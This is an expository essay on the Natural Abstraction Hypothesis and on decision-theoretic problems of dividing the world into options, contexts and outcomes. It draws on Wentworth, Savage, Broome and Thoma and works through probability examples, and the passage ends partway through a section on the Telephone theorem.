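# The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis and the division of the world into contexts and options

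## The problem and the hypothesis

The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis holds that most physical systems have small useful summaries, and that many kinds of mind, human or artificial, learn roughly the same ones. An abstraction here is a summary of a system that keeps the information needed for some predictions and drops the rest. For example, "a cup of hot tea" is an abstraction that leaves out nearly everything about the cup. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want), has been the main developer of the hypothesis since about 2020. The hypothesis is relevant to the theory of choice because a preference has to be about something, and there is no list in physics of the things it could be about.

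### A choice and its physics

Someone stands in a kitchen deciding between tea and coffee. An observer sees two options and a familiar type of situation, breakfast. A physicist's description of the room contains neither. A mug holding a quarter of a litre of water contains about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules, and even in classical physics each molecule takes three numbers for its position and three for its velocity. Describing the whole kitchen takes a much longer list of such numbers, plus the laws by which they change. Nothing in that description marks where choosing tea stops and choosing coffee begins. The person can reach for the tea tin quickly or slowly, or a millimetre further to the left, and each variant sends the particles along a different path. A vast number of these paths count as choosing tea, but they follow the same laws of motion as all the others.

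The list also omits the agent, meaning anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal or a program. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth pointed out that no fundamental physical barrier separates the inside of an agent from the outside. The boundary between an agent and its environment already depends on how somebody summarises the scene.

An option is something an agent can choose, as the agent or the theorist describes it. A context is a type of situation within which the theorist treats the agent's options and preferences as fixed. Suppose the person in the kitchen takes coffee in the morning and tea late at night. If the theorist treats both times as one context, the person seems to prefer coffee to tea and also tea to coffee. The theorist could instead treat every arrangement of the molecules as a separate context, but then no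 preference would ever show up twice, because the kitchen never returns to exactly the same state. "Breakfast" and "late evening" are useful contexts because they lie between these extremes, but nothing in the physical description indicates where to draw their boundaries.

Decision theory normally starts further along. The standard account of preference goes back to the 1944 book on game theory by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. As the pseudonymous writer niplav sets it out in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, it begins with a set Ω of distinct outcomes. A lottery is an assignment of probabilities to the members of Ω, for example tea with probability 0.6 and milk with probability 0.4. The agent compares lotteries, and the comparisons must satisfy four axioms:

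- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B in the same proportion with any third lottery does not change which of them the agent prefers.

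Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u, a number for each outcome in Ω, such that the agent ranks lotteries by their average utility:

A is at least as good as B if and only if Σ p_A(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_B(o)·u(o),

where the sums run over the outcomes o in Ω and p_A(o) is the probability of o in lottery A. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. (Some presentations list a fifth axiom, for lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries.)

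To find the utilities of a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, we set the utility of milk at 0 and of tea at 1. We then offer a choice between coffee for certain and a lottery that gives tea with probability p and milk otherwise, and adjust p until the person is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.6, coffee has utility 0.6.

All of this takes Ω as given, since tea, coffee and milk were specified before the first question. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz acknowledges taking this shortcut. He imagines an agent who wants only certain ready-made "rewards", in part "to bypass some problems that will occupy us later". Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defines a final outcome more generally, as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. This definition works well for finding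 out what rationality demands of preferences, which is Gustafsson's purpose, but it requires that the things the agent cares about are already there to be described. If the agent cares about tea, somebody must already have picked tea out of the 10²⁵ or so numbers, and that is difficult to do well.

### Three claims about summaries

The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis suggests looking for such descriptions in the structure of the physical world. Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three parts, called abstractability, convergence and human-compatibility, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021).

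Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the angle through which the gear has turned. When balls bounce around in a closed box without losing energy, their number, their total energy and the volume they move in stay the same. Chaos, the rapid growth of tiny differences, destroys all other information about where each ball started.

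A computer can be described at several levels of detail. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long examination of Wentworth's work by Chan, Lang and Jenner, starts with the electrons moving through the chips, which are far too numerous to track. An engineer can ignore them, track the voltages at various points, and still predict the machine's behaviour almost as well. A programmer can ignore the voltages too and treat the chip as an idealised logic circuit. Wentworth explains why this works in an early post, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. A person who types "4+3" and waits for the answer can ignore the exact voltages in the arithmetic unit, because only the numbers they encode make a difference a few microns away. Such summaries sometimes fail, as when an overheated chip returns wrong sums, but good ones rarely do.

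Convergence is the claim that many different minds learn approximately the same summaries. The argument for it starts from the fact that some summaries are much better than others. A summary made by discarding information at random will lack crucial details and be full of useless ones. How good a summary is depends on what one wants to predict, so minds will converge if they need to predict similar things. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate why they might need to with the example of a mouse running from a cat. The movements of the cat's individual hairs never affect the mouse in any way it could foresee, because noise drowns out their effects within a short distance. The cat's position and direction do affect the mouse, and they would matter just as much to an animal or a machine with quite different aims.

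The argument depends heavily on distance, since a flea in the cat's fur has good reason to keep track of hairs. Chan, Lang and Jenner accept that the best summary can vary somewhat with a mind's values and surroundings. They think it is clear that most possible summaries are useless to everybody, but much less certain how far the useful ones overlap. Under the hypothesis, minds need not all hold the same concepts, as long as they draw on a common pool and can learn from it when the occasion arises. Somebody who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will pick it up from very few examples on arriving somewhere cold. Wentworth also needs natural abstractions to be discrete, with gaps between them, so that the pool contains definite concepts.

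Human-compatibility is the claim that the summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language. An account of preferences needs this claim to be true. A theory might find a compact division of the kitchen that every sufficiently capable mind learns but that includes neither tea nor coffee. The theory would be good physics, but it would be no use to the person at the counter choosing between the two.

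Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. He expects to establish convergence partly by proving theorems, using experiments to find out which theorems are worth proving. One of these claims could be true while another is false. Chan, Lang and Jenner also separate the hypothesis that minds converge from the proposal that natural abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system carry redundantly. Minds might still converge even if that mathematical account turned out to be wrong.

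### Where the hypothesis came from

Wentworth told AXRP that he came to the subject through biology and finance. Biologists say that the bacterium *E. coli* gathers and acts on information about its surroundings. It keeps swimming while the concentration of sugar rises, and when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Their models of this behavior are equations for chemical reactions inside the cell. Wentworth wanted a way to get from the equations to the statement that the cell is looking for sugar, but found none. He saw a similar puzzle in financial markets. Economists reason about markets as if they had goals, but even an ideal market need not behave like a single agent with one utility function.

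His other motive had to do with human values. People care about trousers, windows and trees, he said in the same interview, and hardly at all about fluctuations of quantum fields. A theory of what people value therefore seems to need an account of what trousers and trees are. Asking people about what they see does not avoid the question, as Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* explains. Suppose an AI system shows someone pictures from two possible worlds and asks for a ranking, and in one of the worlds a genocide is taking place out of frame. The person will rank the two about equally, even though they would much prefer the world without the genocide. Their preference is about things in their own model of the world, rather than the pictures or the positions of particles.

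Such things are latent variables, which are quantities in an agent's model that the agent does not observe directly and that explain what it does observe. The observables are the parts of the world that agents make predictions about, such as one patch of gas or one batch of coin flips. Even a ball in plain view is a latent variable. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an introduction to Wentworth's work, explains that a toddler receives a stream of light and touch and infers the ball from it. The general idea of a ball, as a thing that rolls, bounces and flies through the air in one piece, is even further removed from what the senses provide.

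A theory of values may need a general theory of abstraction to define the things people value. Wentworth concedes that physicists made force and pressure precise without such a theory, but he thinks clean definitions of "water bottle" and "sunglasses" will probably have to wait for one. The same seems true of tea and coffee. For many practical purposes, people list valued things by hand, but such a list gives no guidance about cases its author did not foresee, and another mind may not read it in the same way.

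The early posts, from around 2020, worked out what abstraction is. *What is Abstraction?* describes an abstraction as a model that leaves out some of the information in a more detailed model but still reliably predicts some aspects of the system. The 2021 text added the name, the three claims and a plan to test them, with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund. Wentworth hoped to produce a kind of thermometer for abstractions, an algorithm that could identify the abstractions in any environment. Two years later, Chan, Lang and Jenner found that most of the definitions, theorems and proofs were only informal. They wrote out full proofs of two results. Wentworth also told them that his argument for another result he had hoped for was mistaken, and that he now thought the result had an 80 percent chance of being false.

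*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) is the most recent formal statement. It addresses a worry associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine that two models can make exactly the same predictions about the world yet have entirely different internal parts. Wentworth and Lorell define a "natural latent" and use it to prove conditions under which one agent can be sure that its latent variables translate into those of another. Few people work on these questions. The *Natural abstractions* entry in the Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, puts their number at the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. Sam Eisenstat, another of these researchers, has proposed his own theory of concepts, called "condensation".

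### Tools from probability

The mathematics models a mind as holding probabilities and revising them as evidence comes in. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* defends this modelling choice on the ground that it often approximates the behaviour of brains and neural networks well, whatever happens inside them. Most of what follows needs only five ideas, which we can illustrate with two coins in a bag. One coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Someone draws a coin without being able to tell which it is, and flips it twice.

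A random variable is a quantity with several possible values and a probability for each. Here X₁ is the result of the first flip, X₂ is the result of the second, and Λ (capital lambda) is the identity of the coin. X₁ and X₂ are observables, and Λ is a latent variable.

Two random variables are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other, so that P(X₁, X₂) = P(X₁)·P(X₂) for every pair of values. (The independence axiom for preferences is a different concept.) Two flips of a fair coin are independent, and the probability of two heads is ½ × ½ = 0.25. With the coin from the bag, each flip on its own still comes up heads half the time, but the probability of two heads is ½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.41. If the first flip is heads, the drawn coin is probably the one that favours heads, so the probability of a second head rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

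Two variables X₁ and X₂ are conditionally independent given a third, Λ, if they are independent once Λ is known: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ)·P(X₂ | Λ), where the bar means "given". Once the person knows which coin it is, the first flip gives no further information about the second. If it is the coin that favours heads, the probability of heads on the second flip is 0.9 whatever happened on the first. The identity of the coin accounts for everything the two flips have in common, much as the position of the cat accounts for what the sight and sound of the cat have in common.

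Entropy, H(X) = −Σ P(x)·log₂ P(x), measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in one flip of a fair coin. A fair eight-sided die has an entropy of 3 bits, and a result known in advance has 0. Before the first flip, the entropy of Λ is 1 bit, since either coin is equally likely. After one flip the odds are 9 to 1, and the entropy has dropped to about 0.47 bits. This remainder is the conditional entropy H(Λ | X₁). If it were zero, one flip would be enough to identify the coin. After many flips, the remaining entropy is very close to zero.

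The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly one set of probabilities Q does as a stand-in for the true set P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·log₂( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The divergence is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. Suppose someone treats the two flips from the bag as independent, and so gives each of the four possible results a probability of 0.25. The true probabilities are 0.41 for two heads, 0.41 for two tails and 0.09 for each mixed result. The divergence is about 0.32 bits, but it would be 0.38 bits if P and Q were exchanged. For someone who knows which coin it is, treating the flips as independent gives a divergence of zero.

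Wentworth and Lorell use the measure this way. When one of their conditions holds only approximately, they state the approximation error in bits, as either a KL divergence or a conditional entropy that the divergence reduces to.

The figure of 0.32 bits is the mutual information of the two flips, the amount of information that either one gives about the other. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), Wentworth uses mutual information to explain why he wants exact definitions. Engineers worried that a device might leak secrets by radio could design it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. But correlation captures only one simple kind of dependence, and a clever eavesdropper could recover the secrets from more complicated statistics. If the mutual information between the leaked signal and the internal signals is zero, no eavesdropper can recover anything. Wentworth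 wants a definition of abstraction that would withstand similar pressure, for instance from a powerful AI system told to produce as much as possible of whatever the definition picks out.

### The steps from a room to a preference

Getting from the undivided kitchen to a preference for tea over coffee takes seven steps.

1. Work out what a list of options and contexts must be like before preferences over it make sense.
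2. Choose low-level variables to describe the scene, and look for information that they share.
3. Test whether a summary of that information is a natural latent, which requires that the observables be independent given the summary and that each of them alone reveal it.
4. Get from a single summary to a list of separate objects, such as a kettle, a tin and a person.
5. Check whether other minds arrive at the same objects.
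6. Build contexts and options out of the objects.
7. Attach preferences to the options, and keep them attached when the agent's picture of the world changes.

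## What a usable list of options and contexts must satisfy

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms restrict how an agent ranks lotteries over the outcome set Ω, but not what Ω contains. A theorist can fill it with drinks, sums of money or complete histories of the universe, and the theorem still holds. The choice matters because some outcome sets make the theory predict almost nothing about how people behave, and others misdescribe what people want.

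### Fruit and universe-histories

niplav (2023) complains that the standard examples of Ω are sets of fruit or other small edible objects, with no account of where the set comes from or whether it is finite. Under pressure, defenders of the theory tend to reply that the members of Ω are really whole histories of the universe. This makes sure that nothing is left out, but any behaviour at all then maximises some utility function. Suppose the person in the kitchen picks tea, coffee or neither from day to day in no discernible pattern. Give utility 1 to every history in which the person does exactly what they in fact do, and utility 0 to every other history. The person's conduct maximises this function perfectly, and a falling stone would do just as well by a function of the same kind. niplav adds that nothing guarantees that anybody could compute a utility function over such objects.

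When the outcomes are sums of money, the theory makes definite claims, and people often violate them. The best-known case is the Allais paradox, which the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, presents with amounts adjusted for inflation. Someone chooses between €250 million for certain and a lottery with an 89 percent chance of €250 million, a 10 percent chance of €1.25 billion and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 percent chance of €250 million and a 10 percent chance of €1.25 billion. Many people take the certain €250 million in the first choice and the chance of €1.25 billion in the second. If the utility of nothing is 0, their first choice implies

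u(250 million) > 0.89·u(250 million) + 0.10·u(1.25 billion),

and so 0.11·u(250 million) > 0.10·u(1.25 billion). Their second choice implies the reverse. No utility function over sums of money can produce both choices, although one over universe-histories easily could.

Schwarz's *Objects of revealed preference* describes the same difficulty for an observer trying to infer an agent's preferences from its choices. On a view common in economics, an agent prefers X to Y if it is disposed to choose X when Y is also available. But someone who takes an apple and leaves a banana may prefer apples, want to leave the banana for somebody else, or like taking whatever is on the left. They may even care about having an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris. Economists usually avoid the question by assuming that people care only about "commodity bundles", meaning quantities of goods. Real people care about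 much else, so the resulting utility functions often misrepresent them. If the observer instead includes everything that might matter in the description of each option, the same option never appears in two different choices, and the method fails. Schwarz knows of no good solution.

### How finely to divide outcomes

One might start with coarse outcomes and divide them only where the agent's choices require it. The philosopher John Broome examined the consequences of this approach in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But when Maurice is offered a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences are circular, which transitivity forbids.

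Maurice can answer that staying at home makes him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. If these are two different outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular. From best to worst, he ranks the four outcomes as home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

But the same move works for every circle of preferences. If each outcome's description includes the alternative that the agent turned down, Maurice's three choices involve six outcomes, such as Rome instead of home and Rome instead of mountaineering, and no outcome occurs in more than one choice. Transitivity applies only where two comparisons share an outcome, so it would no longer rule out any pattern of choices between pairs.

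Some limit on redescription therefore seems necessary, and Broome thought that rationality must supply it. On one version of his proposal, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is irrational to mind looking like a coward, Maurice's two evenings at home are a single outcome, and his preferences are circular after all. Another version lets the theorist distinguish the two evenings but requires Maurice to be indifferent between them. Broome aimed the argument at followers of David Hume. They hold that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with one another, so they cannot easily accept a rule that limits what Maurice may care about.

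James Dreier proposed a milder limit in 1996. He would ask Maurice to compare staying at home, having been offered only Rome, with going mountaineering. If Maurice prefers to stay at home, he cares about which alternative he turns down, and the finer description is legitimate. But nobody could offer Maurice this choice, because offering him mountaineering would mean that Rome was no longer his only offer. An observer would therefore have to ask Maurice which he prefers, and could not learn it from his choices alone.

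*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends the Humean view by separating decision theory from a theory of representation. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already contains everything relevant to the agent, and does not assess whether the description is a good one. That task belongs to the theory of representation. The defence may well succeed, but the theory of representation still has to be produced, and without it even clear mistakes are hard to identify. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatened 600 people. Most subjects preferred a programme that would save 200 of them to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, most preferred the gamble. These preferences are not inconsistent if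 "200 saved" and "400 dead" can count as different outcomes.

Dietrich and List (2016) make a more constructive suggestion in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*. They leave the options as the observer describes them, and add an account of how the agent perceives each one, as a bundle of properties. A shopper might see one yoghurt as low-fat and fruit-flavoured, and ignore the number of letters on its label. This partly solves Schwarz's problem, because properties recur even when whole options do not. An observer who knows how the shopper ranks combinations of properties can predict a choice between two yoghurts that the shopper has never seen.

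The observer still needs a list of candidate properties. Dietrich and List warn against including every logically possible one, since the more properties there are, the easier it is to explain any choice. The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis could help here. If the structure of the world determined which properties were available, the observer would have a list before looking at anyone's choices, and could not add a new property whenever someone's preferences seemed cyclic. But the list would have to include properties like "looks like a coward", which is much harder to derive from physics than the position of a gear.

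### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage faced the problem of scale when he built his version of expected utility theory. Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972) starts from states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, a consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl is an act whose consequence is a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten.

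If the omelette is ruined, the cook has to find something else for breakfast, so "break into bowl" should be split into several acts, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Savage thus turns a chain of decisions into a single choice of plan, a principle he calls "Look before you leap". Taken to its limit, the principle requires a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of their life, in every detail, and choose one now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous", because no one could come close to doing it. Even a picnic or a game of chess is too complicated to plan this way.

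People therefore make decisions in what Savage called small worlds, which ignore most distinctions between states. The grand world is the imaginary limit in which nothing is ignored. A small world is satisfactory if decisions within it agree with those the person would make in the grand world. Savage admitted that he was "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds" and suspected that there were no sharp general principles for doing so. He also remarked that everybody has a lot of experience in selecting them and that in practice people largely agree about the selection. The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis, if true, would explain this agreement.

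A badly chosen small world can mislead an observer even when the agent is perfectly consistent. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40 percent chance of hot weather tomorrow and a 60 percent chance of cold, and enjoys ice cream three times as much when it is hot. She can choose between an ice cream voucher valid only if it is hot and one valid only if it is cold. The hot-weather voucher is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to her and the other 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so she takes the first. An observer whose small world contains a single outcome called "ice cream" will conclude that she considers hot weather twice as likely as cold, with a probability of two thirds. Savage knew that small worlds could give the wrong probabilities in this way, and called such a world a pseudo-microcosm.

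Checking whether a small world has this fault would require comparing it with the grand world, which nobody can write down. As Modica (1991) recounts in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, Savage said that he used the idea of a single lifelong decision with "tongue in cheek". He found his own account of small worlds unsatisfactory because it seemed "incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". The statistician Glenn Shafer later called the grand world an outrageous fiction.

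Small worlds also change as people learn. Shafer extended the omelette example by supposing that the cook's guest can taste whether eggs are less than 36 hours old. The outcome "six-egg omelette" now divides into a superb omelette and an ordinary one. Suppose the cook gives the superb omelette a utility of 0.9 and the ordinary one 0.5, and thinks the eggs have a one-in-four chance of being fresh. The old outcome then has a utility of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the shop begins to stock fresher eggs and the chance rises to three in four, the utility rises to 0.8. The cook's tastes haven't changed, but an observer who knew only the coarse outcome would think the cook had begun to like omelettes more.

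The cook in that example at least knows what to add. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* distinguishes two harder cases that do not fit Savage's small worlds. An agent may be unable to say which single consequence an act would have in a given state, or the list of states may be incomplete, so that something the agent had not foreseen happens. A chapter of *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) responds to incomplete lists with learning procedures that allow the agent's concepts to change.

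Modica instead does without the grand world and has the agent suspect that its own list is incomplete. In the usual reading of Savage's theory, an act that leads to a pleasant evening in every state, as far as the agent can tell, is worth exactly as much as the pleasant evening. Modica's agent values the act a little less, because something unforeseen may spoil the evening. It also values an act that seems certain to end badly a little more than the bad ending, because something unforeseen may prevent it. A number between 0 and 1 represents how much the agent trusts its list, and at values close to 1 the agent treats the list as nearly complete. This is a sensible way to allow for gaps in the list, but it doesn't indicate what is missing.

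niplav makes a related point about agents themselves. They do not come into existence fully formed, but revise their models of the world as they develop, and sometimes their preferences too. A list that made sense only for an agent with a finished picture of the world would be of little use to any actual one.

### Acts an agent can perform

Savage's acts are functions from states to consequences, and there are far more of these functions than things a person can do. Schwarz gives the example of an apple that may be made of wax. Taking it results in having an apple if it is real and a wax apple if it is not. Another function assigns having an apple to the state where it is real and having a banana to the state where it is wax. This function is mathematically valid, and most people would prefer it, but someone who cannot tell wax from fruit by looking cannot carry it out.

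To work out which functions correspond to available acts, the theorist has to describe each act in a way that makes sense in every state. "Taking the thing that looks like an apple" makes sense in both states, but "taking an apple" does not, because one of the states has no apple to take. Given a suitable description, the theorist can find the right function by asking what the act would bring about in each state.

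Describing the options wrongly can also make someone's preferences look absurd. Suppose someone knows one cup contains water and the other petrol, but is mistaken about which is which, and picks up the petrol. If the options are "taking the water" and "taking the petrol", this person appears to prefer petrol.

People can act on descriptions such as "taking the thing on the left", but it is hard to attach preferences directly to these descriptions because the preferences change with what is on the left. Schwarz therefore uses "option" for both an act the agent can do, described so that it fits every state, and the gamble over outcomes that the act leads to. A usable division of the world has to supply both and link each act to its gamble.

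Schwarz doubts that suitable descriptions always exist. A person may think it just possible that their arms have become paralysed in the last second. In that state they cannot take the thing that looks like an apple, yet the state should still count in the calculation. One could describe the option more modestly, such as trying to move one's arm, but there may be a further state in which the person cannot even try. These states are so improbable that leaving them out does little harm when choosing an ordinary breakfast, but the problem is more serious for a theory that is meant to be exact.

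### When a context changes the option

Describing contexts raises a similar problem. Thoma imagines someone choosing between two flats with the same rent. Flat A has a short commute and tasteful fixtures but is small and far from nature. Flat B is large and close to nature but has a long commute and tacky fixtures. The person chooses A after an annoying journey to work, but chooses B in an estate agent's office decorated with beautiful pictures of nature. If they consider the journey and the pictures irrelevant to which flat to rent, their preferences depend on context in a way that the standard theory rules out.

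Other circumstances change the option itself. A restaurant's decor, for example, may affect how much somebody enjoys a meal there. Someone who orders a dish in one restaurant and refuses it in another is then choosing between different experiences, so Thoma would include the decor in the description of the options. The agent's own judgement about whether the circumstance matters distinguishes the two cases.

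Dietrich and List build this distinction into their model. In their example, Pauline is a polite dinner guest who avoids taking the last fruit of its kind. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple. William also takes an apple from that basket, but when someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear, the smell of chocolate makes him forget his manners and he takes the banana. Whether a fruit is the last of its kind depends on what else is in the basket, and a description of Pauline's options has to include that property. For William, the context changes which properties he cares about. Dietrich and List allow an observer to attribute different concerns to an agent in two contexts only if the observer can point to a difference between the contexts themselves, so the observer can't invent a new context for every choice that doesn't fit.

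The same test applies to a person who drinks coffee in the morning and tea late at night. If coffee keeps them awake, then coffee at night is a different option from coffee at breakfast, because it comes with a bad night's sleep. But if they drink tea at night only because the tin is at the front of the cupboard, and they agree that this is no reason to prefer it, then the options are the same at both times and only the choice has changed. Caffeine's effect on sleep and the position of the tin are both physical facts. A theory of natural abstractions might identify both as facts that many minds would notice, but an observer could not learn from it which one matters to the person.

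### Vague desires

A person's preferences can be vague even when they know exactly what they care about. Thoma considers someone who simply wants a tasteful flat. Suppose this person is comparing a long row of flats that are identical except for their fixtures. The first is plainly tacky, the last is plainly tasteful, and each differs from its neighbour by something as slight as one ornate golden door handle. A single door handle never seems to turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one, so the person is indifferent between each flat and the next. Yet they clearly prefer the last flat to the first. These preferences violate transitivity, because indifference between every pair of neighbours should imply indifference between the first and last flats.

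Expected utility theory requires the person to draw a line somewhere in the row. They could replace their desire with a more exact one, such as a desire for at most three golden door handles, or keep the vague desire and pick an arbitrary dividing point for this choice. Nothing in the theory or in their original desire determines where the line should go. Even if words like "tasteful" have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover, as some philosophers believe, those boundaries would not help the person find the right flat.

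Exact properties do not remove the difficulty, because a person may have no exact way of weighing one against another. Thoma gives a second set of flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

Someone who counts advantages prefers D to C because D is larger and has a shorter commute, E to D because E is larger and closer to nature, and C to E because C has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. An estate agent who charged a fee for each change of mind could take their money indefinitely. To avoid this, the person has to decide how much floor space is worth an extra half hour on the train, and they may have no settled view. Saying that they are indifferent between C and D does not help, because if D's building contained flats of every size, the theory would require an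 exact size at which one of them became better than C.

Thoma accepts, for the sake of argument, that people ought to make their preferences precise. Thoma uses the term "precision fallacy" for inferring from this that an economist can already measure precisely what is good for them. Several precise rankings may fit a person's vague desires equally well, and until the person adopts one, there is no fact about which is theirs. In Thoma's view, behavioural economists commit the fallacy when they "purify" people's inconsistent choices into the consistent preferences those people would supposedly have if they were rational. The economists then have to choose among the possible rankings themselves, and their own values can easily influence that choice, for example when they assume that a shopper who buys sweets would really prefer something healthier. To avoid this, Thoma points to a framework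 by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, which leaves a ranking undetermined where choices vary with context and the person has made no identifiable mistake.

This kind of vagueness is compatible with the gaps Wentworth expects between natural abstractions. People could agree completely on which concept "tasteful" expresses and still find many flats that are neither clearly tasteful nor clearly tacky.

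### Five tests for a division of the world

A division of the world into options and contexts is usable to the extent that it passes these tests:

1. **The items recur.** An observer can find the same option, or at least the same properties, in more than one choice. "Coffee at breakfast" passes, and an exact arrangement of molecules fails.
2. **They capture what matters to the agent.** If the agent would pay to swap one instance of an item for another instance of the same item, the division is too coarse.
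3. **The agent can bring them about.** For each option there is an act that the agent can perform without first knowing which state the world is in.
4. **They survive learning.** When the agent discovers a new distinction, it can divide the old items or translate them into new ones, and its earlier preferences still make sense.
5. **They tolerate borderline cases.** The division works even if some things fall between two items, and it does not invent a preference where the agent has none.

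## Choosing the low-level variables and looking for what they share

Wentworth looks for a usable division of the world by starting with the full physical description and searching it for information that stays useful far away. The theorist first has to divide the scene into low-level variables. The kitchen could be divided into small cubes of space at successive instants, with one variable for the positions and velocities of all the molecules in each cube. The theorist then asks what can be learned from one cube about cubes on the other side of the room. Nearly all the information in the cube is useless for predicting those distant cubes, and any that is useful is a candidate for an abstraction.

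### Information at a distance

The earliest version of the theory, from 2020, needs a rule for which variables count as near each other. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth leaves the rule to the application, so that variables may be close in space, in time or in a network of causes. A function f is a good summary of a variable X if f(X) predicts everything far away as well as X itself does:

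P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y far from X.

Astronomers predicting the sun's path treat other stars as points, because at such distances little about a star matters except its total mass and where its centre of mass is. Somebody driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the last part of the trip without deciding which streets to take out of San Francisco, because they only need to know which highway they will be on and roughly when they will arrive.

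Wentworth's fuller account of June 2020, *Public Static*, explains why the definition has to include distance. Asking about everything far away fixes in advance the questions a summary must answer. If one could instead choose any set of questions and keep just the information that answers them, the definition would exclude nothing, because any object is a good summary for the questions it happens to answer. A street map of New York, for example, is a good summary of the city for questions about routes.

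The same account extends the definition to a whole system. If X₁, …, X_k are all far apart, they are independent given their summaries:

P(X₁, …, X_k | f₁(X₁), …, f_k(X_k)) = P(X₁ | f₁(X₁)) · … · P(X_k | f_k(X_k)).

Once an engineer knows the digital values of two distant wires on a computer chip, the exact voltage in one gives no further information about the exact voltage in the other.

An agent choosing between options also needs to know what would happen if it changed something. *Public Static* therefore adds a causal version, in which the summary must predict the distant effects of interventions on X. Requiring this for every possible intervention would be too strict. Temperature and pressure summarize the air in a room well, but they would not predict the effects of pushing all the molecules in one region into a corner. Wentworth suggests a weaker condition, in which the intervention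 sets the value of the summary and the molecules take up some arrangement compatible with it.

Little information travels far, partly because noise destroys information that several variables hold only jointly. If someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they match, the two coins together determine the record, but a person who sees only one coin learns nothing about it. By contrast, losing one sensor in an earthquake network hardly matters, because each sensor registers the earthquake on its own.

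Wentworth tested this in 2020 on a simulated system of 1,000 variables, each a weighted sum of a few others plus random noise. When the connections were fairly strong, a single common factor accounted for 98.9 percent of the correlation among the 100 variables he examined, by a standard measure of matrix size. When he varied the strength of the connections in a larger system, the variables jumped from nearly independent to almost perfectly correlated, much as water freezes at a particular temperature. This was a quick test on a very simple kind of system, so it is only weak evidence about kitchens.

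### The Telephone theorem

In 2021 Wentworth gave the idea a more exact form, the Telephone Theorem, named after the children's game in which a message is whispered down a line. Suppose the message is either "dish" or "fish", and each listener mistakes one for the other one time in ten. The first listener has 0.53 bits of information about the original word, and the tenth has less than 0.01. But if listeners never confuse short words with long ones, even the hundredth can be sure that the original was short.

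*The Telephone Theorem* treats the physical world as a game of this kind. In its example, someone tries to measure the temperature of a hot toaster from a distance. The heat reaches the thermometer through successive shells of air. Each shell is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the inside from the outside. If you know the shell's state, the inside gives you no further information about the outside. If M₀ is the toaster and M₁, M₂, … are the shells, then each shell depends on the toaster only through the layer before it. The layers can also be moments in time, such as successive states of a box of gas.

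The theorem concerns the limit of a long chain. In that limit, everything M_n reveals about M₀ is contained in a function f_n(M_n) that keeps its value from one layer to the next:

f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}).

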